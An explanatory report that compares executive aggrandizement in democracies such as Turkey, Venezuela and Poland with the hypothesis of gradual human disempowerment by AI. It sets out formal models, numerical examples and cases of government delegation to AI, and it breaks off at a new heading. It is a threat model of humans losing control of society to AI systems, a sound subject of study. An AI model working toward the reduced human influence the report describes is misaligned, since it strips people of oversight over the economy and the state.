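# Limits of executive aggrandizement as a model for AI-driven gradual disempowerment

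## What are executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment?

Executive aggrandizement is one way democracies decay. An elected leader stays in office and uses mostly legal means to remove, one by one, the institutions that could block the leader's decisions. Political scientists have described it in Turkey, Ecuador, Senegal and many other countries. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgement, people could slowly and lastingly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated seizure of power.

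In both executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment, ordinary people lose control bit by bit while parliaments, courts and elections stay in place. This resemblance can lead people to reason from one to the other, although scholars have decades of cases in which leaders dismantled the limits on their power and none of a society that stopped needing its people.

### Executive aggrandizement

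The political scientist Bermeo (2016) named executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding*. She started from a broader term, democratic backsliding, which she defined as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. She thought this term was too broad to be very useful on its own, since it covers both military coups and presidents who weaken democratic institutions with the help of a friendly parliament, so she divided it into six forms.

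| Form | What happens | Pace | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites oust the sitting executive and keep power | Sudden | Illegal |
| Promissory coup | The same, with a public promise of early elections | Sudden | Illegal, but its leaders present it as a defence of democracy |
| Executive coup, or self-coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution outright | Sudden | Breaks the constitution openly |
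| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | A day or so | Illegal |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before the vote, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot | Months or years | Rarely an obvious violation |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one | Years | Mostly legal |

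In this report, a check is any institution or group that can block, expose or punish the use of power, such as a court, a legislature, the press or the electorate.

The most common forms of democratic backsliding have changed since the Cold War. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s, beginning with Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Open-ended coups and blatant election fraud also became rarer, while executive aggrandizement and strategic election manipulation became more common. These last two often occur together, but manipulation protects the incumbent's chances at the next election, while aggrandizement reduces others' ability to constrain the incumbent between elections.

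Executive aggrandizement differs from a coup because the executive stays in office and the changes happen slowly. A self-coup also leaves the leader in place, but it sets aside the constitution all at once. For Bermeo, the defining feature of aggrandizement is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can say that the people asked for it.

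Turkey is her main example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election decisively and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. Parliament passed more than five hundred laws in his first two years in office. A 2004 revision of the penal code allowed prosecutors to charge journalists for discussing any subject the authorities considered controversial, and Erdoğan himself used later defamation laws against critics. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Elected officials with a strong popular mandate made all of these changes. Some of the changes also weakened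 military and civilian elites with poor democratic records, and even critics saw these as partly democratizing.

The aggrandizer is an identifiable leader who removes checks on their own power and gains from doing so. Aggrandizers do not necessarily want to be dictators. Bermeo thought that many act defensively, and pointed out that all three elected presidents before Rafael Correa in Ecuador left office before their terms ended. She also allowed that some leaders dismantle institutions to deepen democracy. Whatever the motive, someone in government has to make the changes. The legal scholar Khaitan's definition includes such an actor, an elected leadership that "seeks to defang" independent institutions or to pack them with party loyalists. Formal theories of backsliding also start from an incumbent who wants more power.

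The term is still in use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, applies it to the many elected leaders who have gradually dismantled democracy over the past twenty years, and sees clear signs of the same process in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency.

### Gradual disempowerment

Scenarios of AI catastrophe usually involve a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems quickly become much more capable or turn against people together, and human institutions cannot keep up. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how a similar outcome could come about more slowly, an argument they first published in January 2025.

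It rests on a word from AI research. Researchers say that an AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societal systems, such as an economy, a culture or a state, and ask how far these produce what people want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Societal systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
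2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may stop providing what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will make it better at producing them.
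5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
6. If enough systems go wrong together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Such a loss could be permanent, and so would count as an existential catastrophe.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends mostly on the claim that human work helps keep societal systems aligned with human interests. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering these systems. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for human work and cooperation, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For example, if a government builds schools because voters demanded them, that is explicit alignment. If it builds them because its factories and tax office need people who can read,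 children still learn to read without anyone having to vote for it, which is implicit alignment.

A government that relies on taxing people's earnings benefits when they are healthy, educated and in work. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments therefore have a selfish reason to look after citizens, as well as a democratic duty. That selfish reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, much as rentier states, which live off oil or gas, can neglect theirs.

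A ruler also depends on the security forces. Breaking up a protest takes police and soldiers, and they can refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, notes that when states asked huge numbers of people to risk their lives in mass armies, those people made political demands in return. The essay calls the military channel its most speculative one and concedes that even a largely robotic army would need supply chains and maintenance crews. Still, if a government needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war, fewer people can stop it by refusing to take part.

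Law also needs people to draft statutes, argue about what they mean, rule on them and enforce them, and any of these people can object, delay or resign. The Turkish government changed who appointed judges because the courts could not run without them. If AI did most of this work, far fewer people inside the legal system would have the standing to object, and citizens might struggle even to follow the rules they live under. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the end point as a techno-bureaucratic state that works effectively and has no mechanism for democratic participation.

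The argument holds that explicit alignment weakens along with implicit alignment, so voters can't be relied on to make up the difference. Elections might well continue, but a vote has force partly because officials, soldiers, workers and taxpayers can make life hard for a government that ignores it, and automation erodes this leverage. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI progress is very fast, a vote every few years may come too late to affect much.

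Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, even if they live comfortably. Suppose households do 60 per cent of all spending in an economy. Their spending then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, mostly through AI firms trading with one another. Households are twice as well off, but they now account for only 1.2 per cent of spending, so what they want hardly affects what the economy produces. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with a tiny share of spending can be outbid for land and energy by much richer buyers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could therefore end in human extinction, even if it first made everyone richer for years.

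Gradual disempowerment does not require a plan. A firm automates because its competitors have, and it would otherwise lose customers. A ministry hands decisions to AI because the decisions come faster and cost less. Organizations that hold out fall behind those that don't, so fewer hold out over time. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals. No politician or executive has to want this result. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not deny that deliberate power grabs could also happen, but it claims that the process would go ahead without one.

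Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to stop gradual disempowerment even if they noticed it, because the systems they would use to resist are under the same pressure. Citizens might try to protect their economic position through the state, but companies that profit from automation have a strong incentive to influence the state and public opinion, and more and more money to do it with.

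Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes things worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real technological change has always provoked conflict. People react to what they expect AI to do, sometimes well before it does it. His objection is about half right. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance and gives reasons why it might fail, but it doesn't explain when resistance succeeds. Studies of backsliding have material on that, because aggrandizers sometimes lose. At the end of 2015, as Bermeo was finishing her article, the Venezuelan opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature against the party that Hugo Chávez had founded.

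The hypothesis is still a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* reports disagreement over how serious the problem is and how it relates to other alignment concerns, and says it is unclear what anyone could do about it. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

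### What would make one a model of the other

Nobody seems to have compared the two processes at length. Writers on AI and democracy usually ask whether AI could cause backsliding, not whether backsliding resembles gradual disempowerment. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), for example, considers whether AI will accelerate backsliding or guard against it. Cheap surveillance may make an aggrandizer more dangerous, and a country that has lost its independent courts may be slower to react to automation. Aggrandizement could still be a poor guide to gradual disempowerment, because one process can contribute to another without working the same way.

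A few works come closer. Giovanola, writing on AI and citizenship, describes disinformation, polarization, the concentration of private power and automated surveillance together as a "gradual, mutually reinforcing path of democratic backsliding". This stretches the term, because Bermeo's backsliding is led by the state, while the power Giovanola describes is concentrated in private actors whom no electorate can hold to account. The LessWrong essay goes furthest. It argues that strong parties, a lively civil society and the rule of law protect a democracy, but that their strength depends on rulers needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers. However, it focuses on how rulers and elites could gain from the change, so it says little about a process that need not benefit any ruler.

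80,000 Hours distinguishes the two ideas more carefully. It separates AI-enabled power grabs, in which somebody uses AI to take over an institution, from economic forces that make institutions irrelevant and from interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. It also reports that experts disagree about which of the three matters most, and that they could reinforce one another. The comparison therefore has to draw on separate bodies of work, by Bermeo and her successors on executive aggrandizement and by Kulveit's group on gradual disempowerment. Neither group has endorsed drawing conclusions about one from the other.

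Calling executive aggrandizement a model of gradual disempowerment could mean that the two have the same mechanism, that they give the same warning signs, or that the same remedies work for both. One of these can be true without the others. For example, influenza and malaria both cause fever, so a thermometer helps detect either, but a malaria drug does nothing for influenza.

The mechanisms match if the same kind of cause weakens the checks in both cases. In Turkey, a government changed the rules on who appoints judges. With AI-driven disempowerment, courts and voters might lose their power to restrain people and firms without any change in the rules, because those people and firms would no longer need human cooperation.

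Observers of backsliding watch for warning signs such as new media laws, packed courts and changes to the electoral calendar. If gradual disempowerment left all of those untouched, observers could find nothing wrong year after year while it continued. The LessWrong essay suggests looking instead at who owns the productive assets, how far the state depends on widely spread labour and taxation, and how many people must cooperate before a government can use force, though these measures reveal little about whether a president is packing the courts.

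Remedies are the hardest test of the analogy, because a remedy has to act on whatever drives the process. Bermeo cites strong evidence that cutting off aid after illegal takeovers reduced the number of coups. The threat of losing aid works on officers who want it and can decide not to attempt a coup. A thousand firms that each replace a few dozen workers with AI are harder to deter, since any firm that stopped would lose business to the rest.

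## What do the two processes have in common?

The best reason to compare executive aggrandizement with gradual disempowerment is that in both, the loss happens in small steps. Each step has a reasonable defence and makes the next one harder to refuse.

### Small steps with good reasons

In *Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen countries where elected governments weakened democracy, including Venezuela, Hungary and the United States. They argue that the gradual pace itself helps the executive. An executive who gains control of one institution can use it against the next, and small changes of uncertain legality divide and disorient opponents.

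Venezuela shows how this works. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and a new constitution soon gave him more power. But a properly constituted assembly wrote it, it gave him weaker decree powers than the presidents of Argentina and Brazil had, and it allowed voters to recall him. Haggard and Kaufman think the document was a clear sign of autocratic intent in retrospect, though even moderates in his own coalition could not have been sure at the time. Between 2001 and 2003 he filled formally independent agencies with loyalists. In 2002 a group of opposition leaders and officers briefly arrested him, but support for them collapsed when their civilian leader announced that he would scrap the constitution and dissolve the legislature. Chávez could now present himself as the defender of democracy. He survived a recall vote in 2004, and his majority in congress then enlarged the Supreme Court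 from twenty judges to thirty-two and gave the new seats to loyalists. By Haggard and Kaufman's measure, Venezuela stopped being an electoral democracy in 2006, eight years after his first victory. (Not every step in such cases is lawful. They found outright violations of the law alongside the piecemeal legal changes.)

Decisions could pass to AI in a similar way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a route it calls accumulated delegation, in which people hand decisions to systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions or change course.

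Governments have begun to make such handovers. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, announced a programme called WISeR. Private companies in the programme use AI to help decide, before patients receive certain treatments, whether Medicare will pay for them. Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval in advance, according to a June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a member of Congress who opposes the programme. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that the programme began six months after it was announced. WISeR covers six states and treatments such as knee arthroscopy, and should run until the end of 2031.

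Each part of WISeR has a defence. Officials say it protects patients from unnecessary and costly procedures. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that licensed clinicians make the final decision on any denial and that patients can appeal, but that the agency and one of the companies declined to explain how that company's algorithm works. The companies receive a share of the money they save. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agency says this gives them no incentive to deny requests, and promises to monitor denials and cut payments to companies that perform badly. But agency records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF show late responses, technical failures and inappropriate denials in the first months. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because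 few patients use the services WISeR covers.

Another American case involves a very ordinary administrative decision, the choice of new software for drafting rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from official records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than twenty minutes. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* adds that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*).

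The Transportation Department is not a pure example of gradual disempowerment, though. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) connects the plan with the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce and its aim of rescinding many regulations quickly. The Carnegie Endowment sees signs of aggrandizement in the same administration. An executive who wants fewer independent officials and a department that wants faster drafts can both favour the same software, so the two processes may be hard to separate in practice.

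### Institutions that stay in place

Venezuela had a Supreme Court throughout Chávez's presidency, but the court lost most of its independence. Haggard and Kaufman use scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates democratic institutions. A fully independent high court scores about 4 and a subservient one about 0. Venezuela's score fell from 2.39 in 1997 to 0.15 in 2011. The country also kept holding elections, but its electoral authority's independence score fell from 2.89 to 0.24 by 2018.

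Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in a state that relies heavily on AI, where democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Legislators might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Officials would then use other AI systems to carry out the laws. An oversight board could still meet and ask questions, but it might need AI to understand the answers. Voters would still choose the politicians, and the politicians would still formally make the decisions, but both would contribute less and less to what was decided.

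In WISeR, a small-scale example, a clinician makes the decision to deny a patient's request, and the patient can appeal. How much these safeguards protect the patient depends on whether the clinician studies the case or merely approves the software's recommendation, and the written procedure is the same either way.

The two processes are more alike in their result than in how they produce it. Chávez's allies had to change who sat on the Supreme Court before it would stop obstructing him, while an AI-dependent state might not need to change who sits on its courts.

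### Why the next step is harder to refuse

In *Executive absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) use a mathematical model to explain why a court that can permanently stop an executive from gaining authority might not do so before it is too late. In the model, a politician repeatedly claims new authority, and a court upholds or refuses each claim. Any authority the court grants is permanent, and a refusal keeps the politician's authority at its present level for ever. The court wants a limited executive in normal times but a stronger one in a war, a natural disaster or a deep slump, and it doesn't know when such an emergency will come. If it refuses a claim today, it risks leaving the executive too weak for a later emergency.

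In a 2020 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues write the court's payoff in each period as −(*y* − *κ* − *θ*)², where *y* is the executive's authority, *κ* is the amount the court prefers in normal times, and *θ* is the adjustment for current circumstances. The court's loss is therefore the square of the gap between the authority the executive has and the authority the court thinks right.

Suppose, for illustration, that twenty new powers are available. The court wants the executive to have none of them in a normal year and all twenty in an emergency. The chance of an emergency next year is one in five. For simplicity, the court looks only one year ahead.

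In a normal year, the executive claims six powers. If the court upholds the claim, it loses 6² = 36 this year. Next year it loses 36 again if times are normal, and nothing in an emergency, because the executive can then claim the other fourteen powers with the court's approval. The expected total loss is 36 + 0.8 × 36 = 64.8. If the court refuses, it loses nothing this year but faces a one-in-five chance of an emergency with a powerless executive, an expected loss of 0.2 × 20² = 80, so it upholds the claim.

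If the executive had claimed seven powers at the start, upholding the claim would have given the court a loss of 88.2, and the court would have refused. Once the executive has six powers, a refusal leaves it with six rather than none. The court's loss from refusing is then 64.8 in normal times, plus 0.2 × 14² = 39.2 for the risk of an emergency, or 104 in all. Its loss from upholding a claim to seven is still 88.2, so it now accepts a claim it would have refused a year earlier.

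| Year (all normal) | Powers held | Total claimed | Loss if the court upholds | Loss if the court refuses | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 64.8 | 80 | Upholds |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 88.2 | 104 | Upholds |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 115.2 | 122 | Upholds |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 145.8 | 144 | Refuses |

In the fourth year the executive asks for slightly too much. A claim to nine-tenths of the ninth power would have succeeded, and an executive who understands the court will make that smaller claim. If the court refuses a claim, the executive still keeps whatever it won last time, so the court's fallback moves with each successful claim. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) identifies this moving fallback as the main mechanism.

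In the full model, the court foresees every later claim, yet the executive ends up with complete authority. Elections change this only if incumbents are sufficiently likely to lose office, because they then worry about what a rival would do with the same powers. This result depends partly on the model's assumptions. The court can never take back authority it has granted, though real courts sometimes overrule themselves. The model also leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion, and assumes that an emergency could be extreme enough to justify full authority. The 2023 abstract calls the accumulation of authority "often persistent", which is more cautious than the 2020 version.

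The model also complicates the idea that each step makes the next one easier. Each gain makes a higher total acceptable, but the gains tend to shrink. In the example, the executive gains six powers in the first year and at most about one a year after that. An executive who already has a lot of authority can cope with most emergencies, so the court benefits less from granting more.

Delegation to AI also has a moving fallback, but it may lack this brake. Suppose an office where fifty people write safety rules adopts AI for first drafts and lets thirty of them go. A year later, someone proposes that AI also analyse the public's comments on each draft. The original fifty could easily have refused, but the remaining twenty may be too few to do the work themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that delegation wears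 down human capacity, which makes further delegation harder to contest. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline can start before AI is ready, because people stop training for work they expect it to take over. The court in Howell's model has less reason to give way as the executive grows stronger, whereas the office has more reason to delegate as its staff shrinks. If that is right, the loss of control to AI could speed up where the executive's gains slow down. So far this is an argument from incentives, and the Transportation Department's plan is too recent to test it.

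### How trouble spreads

Haggard and Kaufman also stress that the parts of a democracy depend on one another. Fair elections need free speech, free speech needs independent courts, and independent courts need governments that can lose elections. In thirteen of their sixteen countries, scores fell for all four things they measured: the high court, civil society, the media and the electoral authority. *The Anatomy of Backsliding* (2021), their shorter account, adds that courts and the media are typically early targets in countries that become autocracies.

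Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about the economy, culture and the state. People usually expect these systems to correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but an industry can use the same connections to influence the government and the culture. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Lobbying by AI companies, funded by profits from automation, would follow the same pattern. The legal scholar Aziz Huq sees a dependence of this kind already forming. He told Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that AI generally shifts power from private actors to the state, while the state comes to rely on a few companies such as Amazon and Palantir.

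Fixing a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can now afford to live, but their economic problem has become a political one, because they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They see the same risk if governments try to protect culture from AI, because a state that decides which AI content is acceptable gains power over what its citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would help limit that power, but would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI-made culture persuades them to want.

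Not every step leads to another. WISeR provoked opposition within months. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* notes that Senate Democrats invoked congressional review of it, and Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes how a finding by Congress's audit office opened a route to repeal. The programme had replaced some human judgement in Medicare, but it had not weakened the legislators, doctors and patients' groups who objected.

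### Which similarities are specific

Both processes move in small, lawful steps and leave existing institutions in place. These similarities are weak evidence for the comparison because almost any slow institutional change shares them. The British monarchy lost most of its power over centuries while the monarch went on opening Parliament and signing its bills, and most people regard that as progress. Since these features are present when democracy grows as well as when it decays, they don't help much in understanding either.

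Executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment both reduce people's ability to reverse them. Many other processes also have steps that lead to further steps, but lack this feature. Once a country has built its railways to one gauge, for example, each new line makes switching more expensive, but the country can still vote to switch. Venezuelans who objected to the packing of the Supreme Court had lost the court they would have appealed to, and citizens of a heavily automated state could likewise lose the leverage they would need to undo the automation. However, Chávez and his allies chose which check to weaken next, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone choosing the next step.

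## Does the process need someone who intends it?

Recent mathematical theories of backsliding start from a leader who wants something that the existing checks prevent. Grillo and colleagues, who reviewed these theories, avoid the phrase "democratic erosion" because it makes backsliding sound spontaneous, whereas every theory they discuss has "goal-oriented actors" whose choices drive it. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, is supposed to happen without anyone intending it. If the theories only work when a leader has such aims, they may explain little about gradual disempowerment.

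### A model with three players

Grillo and colleagues fit the theories into one general model with three players. The Incumbent is the elected chief executive. The Restrainer is a court, an opposition party or any other body that can resist. The Electorate is the citizens. Policies lie along a line, with the present policy at zero, and each player has a favourite policy, β. If the final policy is *x*, the player loses (*x* − β)², so the loss grows with the distance between the two. The Incumbent also values holding office.

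The game has five steps:

1. The Incumbent proposes a reform that weakens democracy by some amount, ρ. If ρ is zero, there is no attempt.
2. The Restrainer decides whether to oppose it. Opposition costs *c* and blocks the reform with probability *q*. An unopposed reform always passes.
3. The Incumbent proposes a policy. The original rules allow any policy within a distance *z* of the present one, and a successful reform can extend this distance to *z* + ρ.
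4. The Electorate decides whether to support the Incumbent. With its support, the Incumbent stays in office. Without it, the Incumbent still stays with probability φ, which a successful reform can raise.
5. If the Incumbent stays, the new policy takes effect. Otherwise the old one remains.

Aggrandizement is the wider choice of policy in step 3, while a rise in φ represents election manipulation.

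A court acting as the Restrainer should oppose a reform only when *qD* is greater than *c*, where *q* is its chance of blocking the reform, *D* is the harm the reform would do to it, and *c* is the burden of opposing it. If the court has a 30 per cent chance of blocking a reform that would do it 10 units of harm, opposing it is worthwhile only if the burden is below 3. If the reform would do only 2 units of harm, the burden must be below 0.6, so the court may well let it pass.

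The Incumbent moves first and knows all this. In the model, the Incumbent's aims therefore explain both why reforms happen and why each one is sized to what the other players will tolerate.

### What voters try to work out

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, argue that people who are firmly against authoritarian rule can end up supporting a leader who brings it about because they can't see what the leader intends. The leader might be an ideologue, who wants a large change of policy and will use new powers only for that, or a closet autocrat, who wants the powers for their own sake, and both begin with the same reform.

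Poland's courts are the main example. After communism, the Polish parliament passed laws to vet judges for ties to the communist secret police, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck them down. Hardly any judges had been vetted when the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015. The party then sent liberal judges on the Tribunal into early retirement, replaced them with sympathisers, and described this as finishing the removal of communists from public life. A 2018 reform set a retirement age of 65 for judges and made it easier for the party to appoint new leaders to the Supreme Court. Either a sincere anti-communist or an autocrat could have proposed this reform. In a talk covered by The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021), Nalepa said that it did remove holdovers from the communist era and make the courts more efficient, but that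 it also allowed the president to fill the court with supporters.

How much reform will voters accept if they can't tell which kind of leader they have? Grillo and colleagues summarise a 2021 version of the model that gives an answer. The reform ρ can be anything from 0 to 1, and either kind of leader will then move policy as far as the reform allows. Voters want a policy of β, so they lose (ρ − β)² when the leader misses it. They lose a further ρ² if the leader is an autocrat, which has probability α. If they elect the challenger, policy stays at zero and they lose β². When both kinds of leader propose the same reform, voters learn nothing from it, and they keep the leader as long as

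(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β²

which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

Suppose voters want a policy of 0.3 and think there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader is an autocrat. With a reform of 0.5, they lose 0.04 because policy goes further than they want, and 0.05 because of the risk of autocracy. The total of 0.09 equals what they would lose with the challenger, so 0.5 is the largest reform they will accept.

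| Chance that the leader is an autocrat (α) | Largest reform voters accept (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.3 |

Voters who want more change take bigger risks. If they want a policy of 0.6, they will accept the most radical reform possible even with a 20 per cent chance that the leader is an autocrat. (Grillo and colleagues write at one point that the limit falls as β rises, but this looks like a slip, because their next sentence and the payoffs both imply the opposite.) The model also has outcomes in which voters protect themselves better but give up some of the policy change they wanted. If autocrats are common enough, voters may re-elect only leaders whose reforms are very modest.

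Evidence from Poland mostly supports the idea that uncertainty about intentions matters. Chiopris and colleagues report that their survey experiment there clearly supports the model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment around the 2019 Polish elections. People with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to re-elect leaders who made sweeping changes when they were unsure of the leaders' intentions.

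The political scientist Milan Svolik offers a rival explanation, in which voters know a leader is undermining democracy and accept it because they dislike the other side's policies more. Nalepa's survey data gave some support to both explanations. Another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, suggests the two are hard to separate, because partisanship affects what people believe about intentions. Participants thought their own party meant well when it proposed to change checks and balances, and that the other side meant harm. The model assumes all voters share one estimate of α, but in Poland the estimate seems to depend on which party a person supports.

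According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), journalists, judges, civic groups and others who defend democracy are better prepared for obvious threats, such as a violent takeover, than for changes that look legal, and often disagree about whether such changes are a threat at all.

### Sincere leaders remove the same checks

All this could suggest that intentions never mattered much. An ideologue who retires judges early removes the same check as an autocrat who does so, and in the model the two can choose the same ρ. The model may make sincere leaders look safer than they are, because voters suffer the extra loss only under an autocrat. In practice, a sincere leader's successor inherits the weakened court.

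Some leaders in these theories don't want the new powers. In a 2023 model by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato, a leader with moderate aims attacks democratic institutions to make voters fear the worst, then backs down and gains support from their relief. Surprisingly, stronger democratic values among voters can encourage this tactic.

Backsliding needs a leader who sets out to weaken a check on power, though that leader doesn't have to love power. An ideologue may weaken a court only because it blocks some other goal, but still does so deliberately. By contrast, a firm that replaces its accountants with AI probably isn't thinking about checks on power at all.

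| Who acts | What they want | Do they set out to weaken a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Closet autocrat | Power for its own sake | Yes |
| Ideologue | A large change of policy | Yes, because the check blocks the policy |
| Leader who attacks institutions and then backs down | Votes | Yes, for a while |
| Firm that delegates decisions to AI | Lower costs and more customers | No |
| Ministry that delegates decisions to AI | Faster and cheaper decisions | Not usually |

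An ideologue who meets resistance has a reason to fight it, since the reform serves the ideologue's purpose. Most firms have no such stake in people losing influence. A firm might happily keep its accountants if its competitors had to keep theirs. (The companies that build AI may have larger ambitions, which is a separate question.)

### Taking the leader out of the model

Suppose there is no Incumbent, and ρ is now the share of society's decisions that people have handed to AI. Something else has to make ρ grow, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is mainly competition. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supplies. AI systems are easy to copy and can work without rest, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers that mostly don't apply to software.

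Competition can erode human influence without anyone intending it. Suppose there are a thousand firms, and each firm that delegates its decisions to AI gains an advantage worth 10 over any firm that doesn't. Each delegation also does 50 worth of damage to human influence, and the firms share that damage equally, so each loses 0.05. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off delegating, because it loses only 0.05 from its own delegation and either gains 10 or avoids falling behind by 10. But when all of them delegate, the advantages cancel out and each firm is left with a loss of 50, so every firm would have preferred that nobody delegated.

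Competition can produce this result even if some managers refuse to go along, because the firms of those who refuse may not survive. The process still has goal-oriented actors, so it isn't quite the spontaneous erosion that Grillo and colleagues reject, but none of these actors intends the overall result.

States compete as well. A government may worry that if it waits for human officials, a rival that lets AI plan its defence will react faster. Jedlička notes that the present US administration considers the country's AI industry critical to its continued military dominance. People can also delegate to AI without competing with anyone, as when someone confides in a chatbot every evening. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can supply limitless affection and patience, which most people can't get from other people.

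Competition does not always lead to the worst outcome. In another model in the review, two parties take turns in power, and each could tilt elections in its favour while in office. Neither does, because the other would then do the same for ever. This restraint lasts only if both parties have a similar and fairly small ability to tilt elections. Two countries with similar AI industries might restrain each other this way if each could see what the other was doing. A thousand firms would find it much harder, since the only punishment available to them is to delegate to AI too, and that hurts everyone.

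Without a leader, the Restrainer faces a different problem. Suppose a regulator counts the full 50 of damage from each delegation, has a 50 per cent chance of blocking it, and must put in 30 of effort to try. The expected benefit is 25, so the regulator lets it pass. After a thousand such decisions, the total damage is 50,000. At the same odds, a single rule for all the firms would justify up to 25,000 of effort, but someone has to see the thousand cases as one problem before proposing it.

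The Electorate's position changes even more. In the original model, voters who remove the Incumbent keep the old policy. In AI-driven disempowerment, they can vote out a government that allowed the delegation, but its successor faces the same firms and foreign rivals. In the model's terms, φ is high from the start, even though nobody has manipulated an election.

Voters also face a different question than they did with a leader, when they had to estimate α, the chance of a hidden aim. If everyone involved is sincere, α is zero, and the voters in the earlier example accept a reform of 0.6. But if handing over decisions makes people lose control whatever anyone intended, the extra loss of ρ² is certain, and voters should accept no more than 0.3. At 0.6 they lose 0.45, five times the 0.09 they would lose by refusing.

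Evidence of good faith can therefore mislead people about AI, even though it helps them judge a court reform. An honest transport minister who uses AI to get better regulations is still handing over the drafting. Voters need to estimate the combined effect of many such decisions, which they can't learn from any one official's character. They may also not examine these decisions closely. Governments usually present new software as administration, and participants in the Polish experiment on reformers' intentions were less suspicious of an administrative reform than of changes to checks and balances.

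### Does competition explain enough?

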